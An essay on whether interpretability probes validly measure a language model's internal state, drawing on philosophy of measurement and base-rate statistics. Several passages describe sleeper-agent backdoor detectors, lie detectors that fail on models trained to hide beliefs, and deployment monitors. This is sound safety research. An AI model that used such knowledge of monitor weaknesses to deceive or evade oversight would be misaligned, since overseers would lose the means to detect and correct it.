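# What makes an interpretability probe a valid measurement of a model's internal state

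## What a probe is and what it might be measuring

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the internal activity of a larger neural network. For example, a probe might use a language model's activity as it processes text to predict a word's part of speech, the mood of a review, or whether a sentence is true. When a probe predicts its property well on new text, researchers often treat its output as a measurement of something inside the larger network. Whether that is justified depends on what the output is supposed to measure and how the two are connected.

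Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the method to neuroscience. From the early 2000s, neuroscientists trained classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, to predict features of a stimulus from the brain activity it evoked. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively dates the first comparable work on language processing to 2015. A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to networks that classify images and called their classifiers probes. They suggested picturing the probes as thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The comparison is bold because a thermometer is a clear example of a measurement apparatus, a physical system whose observable features correspond to the values of the property being measured.

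Safety research from 2025 and 2026 often uses probes as detectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) discusses monitoring a model's internals during deployment, much as content filters already monitor its text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt causes harmful behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for them in 2024 from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a probe for whether a model relied on a hint that the experimenters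 had planted in the question. Its training labels come from running the model with and without the hint and comparing the probability of the hinted answer. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and passes each token's list separately through a small network. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", the list for "in" picks up information from all the words before it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must reach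 that list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for whether a statement is true. She collects statements whose truth nobody disputes and labels them: "Paris is the capital of France" gets a 1, "Penguins can fly" gets a 0. She runs each one through the language model and records the activation at the last token of some middle layer. The text itself plays no further part. A linear probe takes the activation, h, and computes

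score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number that shifts the result. The product w · h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number x between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0, with a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. The language model stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio insist on this because a probe that changed the network during training would be no use for describing it.

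Now take h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1. Then

w · h + b = (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 1.5

and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. With the usual cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the statement as true. The 0.82 is the reading, what the instrument shows. If the researcher goes on to conclude that the language model takes the statement to be true, that conclusion is the outcome, the value she assigns to the model on the strength of the reading. It's tempting to hear 0.82 as an 82% chance of something. An 82% chance of what, though?

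### Accuracy, reliability and validity

The usual evidence for a probe is its held-out accuracy, which is how often it is right on examples it wasn't trained on. Researchers test on separate examples because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can fit patterns that occur only in those examples. Alain and Bengio studied one image network whose early layers had activations with several million entries, and they warn that an overfitted probe would make the measurements meaningless.

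A probe that sometimes makes errors can still score perfectly on a small held-out set. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether linear probes could detect changes the experimenters had made to a model's activations. They trained each probe on 144 activations and tested it on 48 others, and at several layers the probe made no errors. The paper reports this as an absence of errors rather than an estimate of accuracy, which seems right, because a probe with a 5% error rate would still classify 48 independent cases correctly about one time in twelve.

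Even if a probe is highly accurate on a large test set, we still need to know whether it is reliable (gives the same reading again) and valid (measures the right thing). A thermometer on a sunlit wall may reliably show 31 degrees every day at noon and still be a bad guide to the air temperature.

A trained probe is reliable in one sense, because it is a fixed formula and the same activation always yields 0.82. A harder test is to retrain it. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists choices that can change the result: the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights), when training stops, how unequal classes are handled, and how examples are split between training and testing. If a second probe, trained with equally sensible choices, gave the Paris sentence 0.55, the researcher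 would have reason to doubt the first reading before even asking what it measured.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) argues that held-out accuracy can't settle whether a probe is valid. Suppose the target is whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. One score is 1 for good service and 0 for bad. A second score adds 0.5 to the first if the reviewer liked the food. Reviews with bad service then get 0 or 0.5, and reviews with good service get 1 or 1.5, so a cut-off of 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly, as it does with the first score. But rewriting only the sentence about the food will change the second score and not the first.

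The same thing happens with real probes. Klein trained many of them on reviews selected so that opinions of food and service agreed nine times in ten, then kept the probes whose held-out performance was statistically equivalent to the best. In one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the opinion of the food shifted these probes' "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. Klein's remedy, drawn from the theory of psychological testing, is to list the other properties a score might reflect and check each one. Passing these checks is necessary but doesn't prove that the score measures the property it is named for, because it may reflect another property that nobody thought to check.

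### Four magnitudes behind one score

Suppose a truth probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 0.82. That score could measure at least four quantities, and whether the probe is valid depends on which of them it is meant to measure.

The most modest claim is that the probe measures the activation's position along w, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activations. In the worked example, w · h is 2.5 and the arrow's length is about 2.29, so the activation lies about 1.09 units along the arrow's direction, and 0.65 units past the boundary where the score would be 0.5. The reading is a valid measurement of this position by arithmetic, unless the researcher has made a mistake such as recording the wrong layer. The same would be true if w were made of random numbers, because the claim is only about position, not about truth or Paris.

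A larger claim is that the layer contains decodable information about truth, meaning that some probe can predict from its activations whether a statement is true. This claim concerns a pattern across many activations, so a single score of 0.82 can't establish it. Held-out accuracy is the natural evidence, but it can mislead in both directions. A linear probe can miss information that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did, in several languages. A probe with no limit on its complexity has the opposite problem of decoding too much. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the eye, though nobody thinks the retina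 recognizes objects.

For this reason, a linear probe is better described as measuring how accessible the information is than how much there is. Each layer of an image network computes its activations from the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the picture than that layer did. Yet when Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to an image classifier called ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% in the deepest layers they probed. The error fell because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear formula can use.

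A probe may also decode a property that only coincides with the intended one in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined truth probes by Azaria and Mitchell that did very well on statements like "Penguins can fly". The datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had decoded something that coincided with truth on the original statements but wasn't truth. Adding negations wouldn't rule out every property that coincides with truth. A statement undisputed enough to go into a training set is usually also easy to verify online and widely believed, and the labels don't separate these properties from truth.

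If the decoded information really is about truth, the researcher may want to make the stronger claim that the network uses a representation of truth. This means that the difference between true and false in the activations causally affects what the network writes next. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and they consider it inappropriate to use probing to claim causal relevance. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this point with an older debate about what makes a state of a brain or a machine represent anything. On one family of views, a state represents cats because it correlates with cats. On another, it represents cats because of its effects, such as making the system talk about cats or seek them out when the state is strengthened.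 Many philosophers now appeal to both. Probing alone can show only the correlation, so a probe that is valid for decodable information does not yet show that the network uses that information. Evidence of use requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations.

The strongest interpretation of the 0.82 is that the language model believes Paris is the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that if a sentence scores high, its negation scores low, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its score. The same decoding method should work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. And the representation should guide what the model does. Claiming that the model believes something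 therefore means claiming that it uses the representation and that the representation meets the other three requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has such a representation, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests models for honesty, also describes whether to attribute beliefs to models as a matter of debate.

While that debate continues, experimenters use working definitions of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters check this by sampling five answers to each question, and they drop the questions the assistant gets wrong. Researchers can test a probe against belief defined this way, but the definition ties belief closely to what the model is disposed to assert. A sceptic could accept a probe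 as a valid measure of that disposition and still deny that the model believes anything.

Lie detection shows most clearly why the difference matters. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim or have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief while their answers denied it. Two activation probes and a third detector, which uses the probabilities of the model's answers, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the corresponding original models when those were prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

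Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They say these detectors may still help an auditor, even if they only detect something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. An auditor deciding which conversations to read first can use a score that is valid only as a measure of decodable information. But a safety argument that depends on the claim that a model does not believe it has a certain goal needs a score that is valid as a measure of belief.

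## Three conditions for a measurement apparatus

Whether a probe can measure a model's beliefs depends on what makes anything a measurement apparatus. Philosophers disagree about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sorts their answers into mathematical, operationalist, realist and other accounts. Muller (2013), in *Circumveiloped by Obscuritads*, gives a short list of conditions that a device can be checked against one by one. He proposed them while writing about quantum mechanics, whose standard version has one rule for systems that nobody is measuring and another for systems that somebody has just measured. He wanted a general concept of measurement that fits what happens in every laboratory, and he was willing to exclude some uses of the word to make the concept clear.

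### Muller's definition

For Muller, measuring is a deliberate act, and a full description of it includes five things: the person measuring, the physical system, the magnitude being measured, the apparatus, and the value obtained. When a nurse weighs a patient, the system is the patient's body, the magnitude is mass, the apparatus is the scale, and the value might be 86 kg. Counting is also measuring, and a teacher who counts 23 children in a classroom has obtained a value with no error.

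The harder task is to say which physical systems can serve as the apparatus. Muller calls a system M a measurement apparatus for a magnitude A if it meets three conditions:

- **M1.** M is observable. A normal person standing in front of it in daylight with open eyes would see it.
- **M2.** Observable features of M correspond one to one with sets of values of A.
- **M3.** This correspondence results from an "A-relevant" physical interaction between M and the system that has A.

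M2 refers to sets of values because instruments have limited accuracy. An ammeter reading of 1.04 milliamperes, accurate to within 0.07, corresponds to the set of currents from 0.97 to 1.11 milliamperes.

To show why M3 is necessary, Muller imagines a man called Dupe, who looks at a few objects on a table and writes down an arbitrary number for each. Dupe claims to have measured their masses. The ink marks are observable, and each mass goes with its own number, so M1 and M2 hold. But Dupe could have written any numbers he liked. Muller argues that we can't control the outcome of a real measurement, whatever we hope or fear it will be. Dupe's numbers don't come from any interaction between the objects and the paper.

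Dupe's trick works because a one-to-one correspondence is easy to produce when it has to cover only a few cases. Any list of different numbers corresponds one to one with any equally long list of different masses. Similarly, an overfitted probe gives the researcher the scores she asked for on its training examples. The scores on held-out examples are beyond her control in Muller's sense. She can also train probes on arbitrary labels to find out how well a probe can match labels by itself.

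An apparatus doesn't have to be something people built. Muller's example is a young tree in a park, which measures whether there is wind. The value is 1 if the tree visibly sways and 0 if it stands still. The tree qualifies because the wind moves its branches, even though nobody designed it for this. Conversely, a device doesn't seem to become an apparatus for measuring a magnitude just because someone designed it to measure that magnitude and named it accordingly.

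Muller defines the "A-relevant" interaction in M3 as the one that appears in the explanation of how the apparatus's observable features come to correspond to values of A. He accepts that this makes measurement depend partly on what people know, and he thinks it should, because to measure is to acquire knowledge.

Muller says he would be surprised if his definition covered every measurement, and he leaves two cases open. The first is measuring a table with a tape measure. The table and the tape only absorb some of each other's radiation, and Muller doubts that this interaction is relevant to length. The second is a clock, where it isn't obvious which system is being measured. Perhaps a clock measures its own path through space and time, which would make the apparatus and the system the same object, but that answer presupposes the theory of relativity.

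### The five places, filled for a probe

Muller doesn't discuss neural networks, and the nearest work on probes addresses different questions. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for when a component of a language model represents a property, and uses probes to apply them. The criteria apply to the model rather than the probe. *Case Study*, from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out standards for interpretability claims, assesses probing as an instrument, including its reliability and calibration. But it assumes that a probe is an instrument and evaluates how good it is. Applying Muller's conditions to a probe goes beyond what these sources claim.

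| Place | Weighing a patient | Probing a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The nurse | The researcher |
| Magnitude | Mass | Position along w, decodable information, use, or belief |
| System | The patient's body | The language model, running on a computer |
| Apparatus | The scale | The computer that runs the probe and displays the score |
| Value | 86 kg | The outcome, such as "the model believes this" |

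The person doing the measuring is easy to identify in a laboratory but harder to identify in deployment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that monitor a deployed model and can trigger a safeguard against misuse when the score passes a threshold. If nobody looks at the score, there is an apparatus at work under Muller's definition but nobody measuring, unless we count the engineers who set it up. This seems harmless, since a thermometer is still a measuring instrument when nobody is reading it.

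The system and the apparatus must both be physical, so they have to be the computers that run the model and the probe, rather than a file of weights and the formula sigmoid(w · h + b). Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model's computations run on physical hardware, even though the model interacts with the world almost entirely through text. The computer that runs the probe is as visible as a bathroom scale, which is enough for M1, although philosophers could dispute whether anyone can judge what its display shows just by looking.

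A researcher could also treat the language model and the probe together as one apparatus for finding out whether sentences are true, instead of treating the model as the system being measured. The training labels fit that arrangement better, because labeling "Paris is the capital of France" with a 1 records a fact about Paris and nothing about the model. If she wants to measure what the model believes, she has fitted the probe to the truth of the sentences, hoping that truth and the model's beliefs agree on her examples.

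The last place is for the outcome, and 0.82 is only the reading. The outcome the researcher may enter there depends on which magnitude she chose, as does whether M2 and M3 hold.

### What produces the score

Suppose the magnitude is the activation's position along w. The computer copies the activation from memory and applies the probe's formula. This fully explains how the score comes to correspond to the position, so M3 holds trivially.

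M2 holds as well. The sigmoid function always rises with its input, so no two positions have exactly the same score. Rounding makes each displayed score correspond to an interval of positions, as with the ammeter. With the weights from the earlier example, a displayed score of 0.82 corresponds to any position from about 1.08 to 1.11 units along w, and a displayed 1.00 corresponds to any position beyond about 2.75. Copying an activation also leaves the model's calculation unchanged, which gives the probe an advantage over ordinary instruments. *Reality facing quantum mechanics* (2019), which describes measurement much as Muller does, notes that a thermometer slightly disturbs the liquid it touches.

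The same probe fails if the magnitude is whether the network uses its information about truth. Suppose the network uses this information until an engineer edits the layers above the one the probe reads, making them ignore the direction w. The activation for "Paris is the capital of France" stays the same, because it comes from earlier layers, so the score is still 0.82 even though the network has stopped using the information. The same score now corresponds to two different values of the magnitude. The probe's contact with the model can't produce the right correspondence, because it doesn't extend to the layers where the information would be used.

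Belief is the difficult case because nobody has explained how a belief that Paris is the capital of France, if the model has one, moves the activation along w. This is so even though every physical step from the sentence to the score can be inspected. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the kind of mechanism that would explain it, in which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to output. If researchers found such a tag and showed that it sets the activation's position along w, they would have a belief-relevant interaction. Until then, the score may track something else that accompanies belief in the test sentences.

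Whether truth probes meet M3 for belief is therefore an open question, and how open depends on an ambiguity in Muller's definition. If people must already have the explanation, no truth probe is a belief-measuring apparatus today, though one could become an apparatus later without any change to its weights. If a correct explanation only has to exist, a truth probe could already be measuring belief without anyone being able to tell. The second interpretation is attractive because it makes M3 a fact about the device, but a researcher who has to defend a measurement needs the explanation either way.

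A probe interacts with a language model in the same way whatever it is supposed to measure, which raises a further difficulty, similar to Muller's doubt about the tape measure. A thermometer's mercury expands because the liquid around it is hot, so its interaction with the liquid involves temperature in particular. But a part-of-speech probe and a truth probe both copy the activation and multiply it by a list of weights, and only the weights differ. Nothing in the copying is specific to belief, so if any part of the process is relevant to belief, it must be how the model computed the activation before the probe received it.

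This problem may not be fatal, because a tape measure has it too. The exchange of light between the tape and the table isn't specific to length, but we trust the tape because we can explain why its markings correspond to lengths. M3 is most plausible as a requirement for that kind of explanation, which would include a physical interaction, though the interaction may not be what explains why the readings match the property being measured.

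Training a measurement device makes it harder to explain why the device works. The AI safety forum post *what makes a good measurement device* imagines making a thermometer by asking many people to stick their fingers in things and report how hot they are, then training a neural network to reproduce the reports. This device could match its training reports very well. A real thermometer also uses a regularity in the world that its builders noticed, namely that its reading predicts which of two objects will cool when they touch. The post is mainly an argument against training networks to imitate human explanations of other networks, but a probe trained on human labels is fairly similar. The probe may capture a regularity in the model, but the person training it doesn't have to notice or understand one to finish the training.

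Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, prefers to read the model's own neurons directly, partly because this puts nothing trained between the model and the reading. He still requires something like M3. He counts a reading as a measurement only if prior checks give evidence that its numbers come from the model's response, and not merely from the choice of prompts or the arithmetic. The magnitude he measures is much less ambitious than belief. It is how much more strongly each neuron responds to a programming construct, such as a "for" loop, than to the same word used in another role.

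A probe can appear to work even when its output doesn't come from a relevant interaction. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) documents six ways that measurements of a language model's internals went wrong during one research program, and warns that such failures return "a plausible number instead of an error". Dupe's numbers would also have looked plausible if he had chosen them more carefully.

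### One-to-one correspondence or reliable correlation

Taken strictly, M2 rules out any probe for belief that ever makes a mistake. If a probe scores two statements at 0.82 and the model believes only one of them, that reading doesn't correspond to a single value. Muller deals with inaccuracy by letting a reading stand for an interval, which works for an ammeter because its errors are small compared with its scale. This doesn't work for a magnitude with only two values, because the only set larger than "present" is "present or absent", and we learn nothing from a reading that corresponds to that set. If belief comes in degrees, a reading can stand for an interval again, but an interval wide enough to cover a probe's worst errors may cover nearly the whole scale.

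The tree in the park has the same problem. A child might shake it on a still day, or a breeze might be too faint to move it. Muller presumably means the correspondence to hold under ordinary conditions. A defender of probes could make the same assumption, but then someone has to specify those conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a model that stores truth along one direction but reverses the direction depending on the subject matter. A high score would then mean "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic. The correspondence could be perfect within each subject, but a researcher who didn't know about the reversal would still mistake true for false and false for true in half the subjects.

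Held-out accuracy is also problematic under M2 when the magnitude is how much decodable information a layer contains. Here the apparatus is the whole procedure of training and testing a probe, and the reading is the accuracy. According to Mechanistic Validity, an accuracy of 75% could mean either that the model represents the concept weakly or that the probe is too weak to find it.

We could weaken M2 by requiring only a reliable correlation instead of a one-to-one correspondence, so that high scores are much more common when the model is in the state than when it isn't. The forum post on measurement devices proposes an intermediate standard, under which a simple output must predict other things almost deterministically across a broad range of contexts. Real instruments probably don't meet any stricter standard, so weakening M2 in some way seems unavoidable. But doing so has a drawback, which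 is easiest to see in an example with numbers.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an auditor uses a probe to detect a rare state, such as an intention to deceive the user. The probe raises an alarm in 95% of the cases where the state is present and in 1% of the cases where it is absent. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 have the state and 9,900 don't. The probe raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 49% of its alarms are correct.

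By the usual standards, the auditor's probe is excellent. It classifies 98.96% of the inputs correctly, though a probe that never raised an alarm would score slightly better, at 99%. Its d′, a common measure of how far apart a detector separates two groups in standard deviations, is about 4. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* counts an instrument as discriminating if its d′ is above 1.5.

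Only the rarity of the state makes its alarms so doubtful. The same two rates give very different results as the state becomes more or less common:

| Share of inputs with the state | Correct alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

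Researchers often test probes on data in which half the examples have the state, as in the top row. An auditor looking for rare misbehavior has data more like the rows near the bottom, where few examples have the state.

Medical screening has the same problem. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* describes a depression test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 85% of healthy people. Only 40% of patients who test positive have depression when 10% of the patient population is depressed, but more than 80% do when 45% is. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with reverse inference, in which they infer from activity in a brain region that a certain mental process took place. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that the strength of this inference depends on how common the process is in the task the person is doing. The base rate for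 a probe likewise depends on what users are asking the model to do.

Reducing false alarms would help the auditor more than catching more cases. If her probe caught every case, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 49% to 50%. If it still caught 95% but raised false alarms in only one ordinary case in a thousand, the share would be 91%. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that check whether citations are real. When 2% of citations were fake, about 4% of GPT-5.1's alarms were correct, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught fewer fakes but raised far fewer false alarms. The engineers behind the Gemini probes also gave false alarms the most weight when they compared errors.

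The auditor's probe is reliable in the sense that its readings depend strongly on the state, since it raises an alarm 95 times as often when the state is present as when it is absent. But an individual alarm is not a reliable guide to the state, because only about half of the alarms occur when the state is present. If readings and states corresponded perfectly one to one, an alarm would always mean that the state is present, however rare the state was. With a correlation, we can infer the state from an alarm only if we also know how common the state is among the inputs. A reliable correlation can therefore replace M2 only if it includes the rate of each reading in each state and the population of inputs for which those rates hold.

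Wilam's first requirement is that a measurement come with a declared population of this kind. For his neuron readings, he generates prompts whose features occur as often as they do in a large collection of real code, and he logs every choice. The auditor would need an equivalent description of the conversations she monitors. She would also have to be careful about how she records the outcome, because an alarm justifies her only in saying that the odds of the state being present are about even, which isn't a value of the magnitude. Those odds are still very useful for choosing which conversations to read, because only one in a hundred conversations chosen without the probe would have the state.

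All of this assumes that the two rates stay fixed when the inputs change. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating the corresponding rates of a medical test as stable for most purposes, although they can vary with the population. This assumption is less safe for probes. The truth probes that lost much of their accuracy on negated sentences had error rates that depended heavily on phrasing. If the auditor's false-alarm rate were 2% on real conversations, only 32% of her alarms would be correct.

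The rarity of the state also limits how well she can check the rates. Ordinary examples are plentiful, and they can help with both training and testing. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi, 2026) found that when only one to ten examples of the rare state were available, training with many ordinary examples generally worked better than training with equal numbers of each. In testing, if a probe raises no alarm on 3,000 independent ordinary inputs, she can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such inputs is below one in a thousand. But she needs real cases of the state to measure how many the probe catches. If she has only ten, a probe that misses a fifth of cases would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

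## Whether the instrument must be observable without aid

Muller's condition M1 requires a measurement apparatus to be observable. Muller argues that an instrument we could neither see nor hear would be of no use to us. For example, an auditor can't count a probe's false alarms unless she can tell when it has raised one. A computer running a probe seems to meet M1, but how useful that is depends on what exactly a person can observe.

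### What a person can judge by looking

A physical system is observable by Muller's test if any person of sound mind and normal eyesight would see it when standing in front of it in daylight. Nobody has to look, so a thermometer locked in a cupboard is still observable.

Muller has a separate test for descriptions. A description is an observation predicate if everyone in that position would judge that it applies, or that it doesn't, using only their eyes and their knowledge of the language. "The pointer is at the 22" passes. Someone who has never learned numerals couldn't judge it, but the test is for people who know the language, and that includes numerals.

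He gives an example of a description that fails. A girl in Egypt around 2000 BC has been taught that the sun is the god Raa, and one morning she looks up and says that a god has appeared in the sky. "Is a god" is not an observation predicate, because understanding it requires a religious theory about gods as well as knowing how to use words. This is true even though she formed the judgment by looking and it may not have felt like an inference.

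The boundary between language and theory is not sharp. If "Raa" were only the local name for the bright disc, "Raa has risen" would count as an observation. One way to find the theory in a description is to ask what the speaker would take back if the theory turned out to be false. If the girl stopped believing in gods, she would take back "a god has appeared" but keep "something bright has appeared".

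A researcher reading a probe's output might report "the screen shows 0.82" or "the screen shows deception." Only the first uses an observation predicate. If the probe turned out to respond to fictional dialogue, she would have to withdraw her claim about deception, but the screen would still have shown 0.82.

A designer could easily obscure this difference by replacing the number with a red light labeled "DECEPTION". Seeing the light and reading the label would still not be the same as seeing that the model is deceiving someone. A researcher who has worked with the light for a year might feel that she simply sees deception when it comes on, but the girl could have said the same about her god.

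*Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) allows a measuring instrument's display to show additional indications only if users can't confuse them with the officially controlled ones. A probe's display could follow the same rule by showing the score separately from any interpretation of it.

### Which part of a probe is the apparatus

People often use "the probe" to mean the trained weights, but Muller's definition requires a physical system, and a list of numbers isn't one. A stored copy of the list is physical, but someone looking at the drive with the naked eye would see only its case and couldn't tell whether it held a truth probe, a part-of-speech probe or nothing at all. Printing the weights would make them visible, but they wouldn't change with what the language model was doing, just as the markings on a thermometer don't change with the temperature.

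The computer that runs the probe and displays the score is a better candidate, and it passes M1. But it would pass M1 even without its screen, since it would still be a visible grey box, though nobody could get a reading from it. The box fails M2, which requires observable features of the apparatus to correspond to values of the magnitude, because it looks the same whether the score is 0.82 or 0.12. The computer therefore qualifies only together with something that makes the score perceptible, such as a screen, a printer or a speaker that reads it aloud.

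A voltmeter has the same arrangement. Its workings are hidden in a case, and many people who use one couldn't describe them. They see the pointer at 22 and conclude that the circuit has a potential difference of 22 volts, which they can't observe directly. So the common complaint that a probe is a black box doesn't show that it fails M1. The complaint is a stronger objection under M3, which concerns how the readings come about.

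The apparatus could also be the whole procedure of collecting labeled statements, recording activations, and training and testing the probe. This seems wrong for a single reading of 0.82, just as a thermometer doesn't include the glassblower who made it. It is more plausible when the reading is a held-out accuracy, such as 94%, but a procedure is a series of actions, so strictly the apparatus would be the computer that carries it out. "The screen shows 94%" is also an observation predicate, but the 94% depends on the choice of labels and test examples, which isn't visible on the screen.

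### Van Fraassen's reason for relying on the senses

M1 gives human eyesight a special role. The best-known defender of such a role is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001). His constructive empiricism holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. He counts only perception without instruments as observation. Jupiter's moons are observable because we could see them from close enough, but atoms are not, because we couldn't see one from any position.

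The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports that van Fraassen defended drawing the line at what we can observe unaided. He argued in 1985 that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, so the limits of what we can experience should matter to what we believe. He later questioned that claim about experience in a 2002 book. Paul Churchland objected that it is an accident that humans can change their location but not their size, and that an accident can't matter so much. Van Fraassen replied that the line doesn't mark a difference between kinds of things in the world and matters only to the attitude we take toward theories.

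Van Fraassen holds that instruments create new phenomena for us to see, which our theories then have to fit, rather than revealing hidden things. He compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which many people can see and photograph although there is no colored arch at any particular place. A tree's reflection in water is different, because we can also look at the tree and check how the tree, the reflection and our position are related. With a microscope we can only postulate such relations. Paul Teller rejects this view of microscopes but finds it convincing for voltmeters. A probe's output is more like a voltmeter's, since it is a number rather than a picture that someone could take for a view of the thing itself.

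On this view a probe passes M1, because the computer and the displayed score are observable. Everything behind the display is unobservable, including the electrical states in memory that store the activation. Displaying the activation as a column of numbers only gives the researcher another screen to look at. She could remain agnostic about everything behind the display and still use the probe, just as an agnostic electrician could use a voltmeter to predict whether a lamp will light. For example, the scores might predict which transcripts contain false statements, which she can check by reading them. Constructive empiricism therefore treats a probe no worse than a voltmeter, but it doesn't oblige her to believe in the state that either instrument is supposed to measure, however well the predictions turn out.

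### Votsis's case for extending observability

Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, replies that van Fraassen never explains why the senses deserve our trust. His own explanation is that, under some actual conditions and within some range, a sense organ tends to produce similar outputs for similar things and different outputs for different things, and that using those outputs helps us predict the world and act successfully in it.

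He defends each part by imagining what would happen without it. If the constellation Orion produced a different sensation every clear night, we couldn't recognize it again. An organ that always produced the same sensation would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't distinguish a nourishing berry from a deadly one. And if acting on our sensations never helped us, we would lose our best evidence that they carry information about the world, since we can't compare them with the world directly.

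This explanation doesn't require the detector to be a biological organ. When Bushby and colleagues imaged thin slices of an embryonic chick's cornea with an electron microscope, slices from nearby positions produced similar images, and different structures within the cells looked different. Collan and colleagues found that electron microscopy was essential or influential for diagnosis in about three quarters of the kidney biopsies they analyzed. Votsis concludes that such instruments deserve the same trust as the senses. He calls a thing "groundedly observable" if members of some community have access to a detector that meets these requirements for it, so atoms count as observable.

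Ian Hacking's example of the microscopic grid supports the same conclusion. A draftsman draws a large grid with letters in its squares, a machine shrinks it until the letters are too small to see, and almost any kind of microscope then shows the same letters. Hacking finds it impossible to doubt that the tiny grid has that structure, because people made it that way. Van Fraassen answers that whether they succeeded is the point in dispute. Votsis finds this answer baffling, and argues that an agnostic has no good account of why microscopes that work on unrelated principles agree. He thinks calibrating them against each other can't explain the agreement, because calibration can't make an instrument produce just any output. A microscope adjusted to match a device that always outputs concentric circles would probably still not show circles when pointed at a grid.

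The position of an activation along w does well by Votsis's standard. The score tracks the position until the display reaches 1.00, which is enough because a detector needs to be sensitive only within a range. The position is groundedly observable if the scores also help someone predict or influence what the model does.

Belief is a harder case. The truth probes that did well on sentences like "Penguins can fly" and badly on sentences with "cannot" didn't respond consistently to what the model presumably took to be true. A defender could reply that Votsis requires consistency only under some conditions, and that perhaps these probes need sentences without negation just as eyes need light. But a person in a dark room usually notices that she can't see, whereas a probe applied to a negated sentence still gives a score, with no sign that anything is wrong.

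If a probe met Votsis's standard for deception, deception would be observable by means of the probe, but people would still need a theory to recognize it in a number. "The screen shows deception" would therefore not become an observation predicate. Votsis points out that a layperson can recognize dark patches and jagged lines in an electron microscope's image, but needs theory to describe them as parts of a cell.

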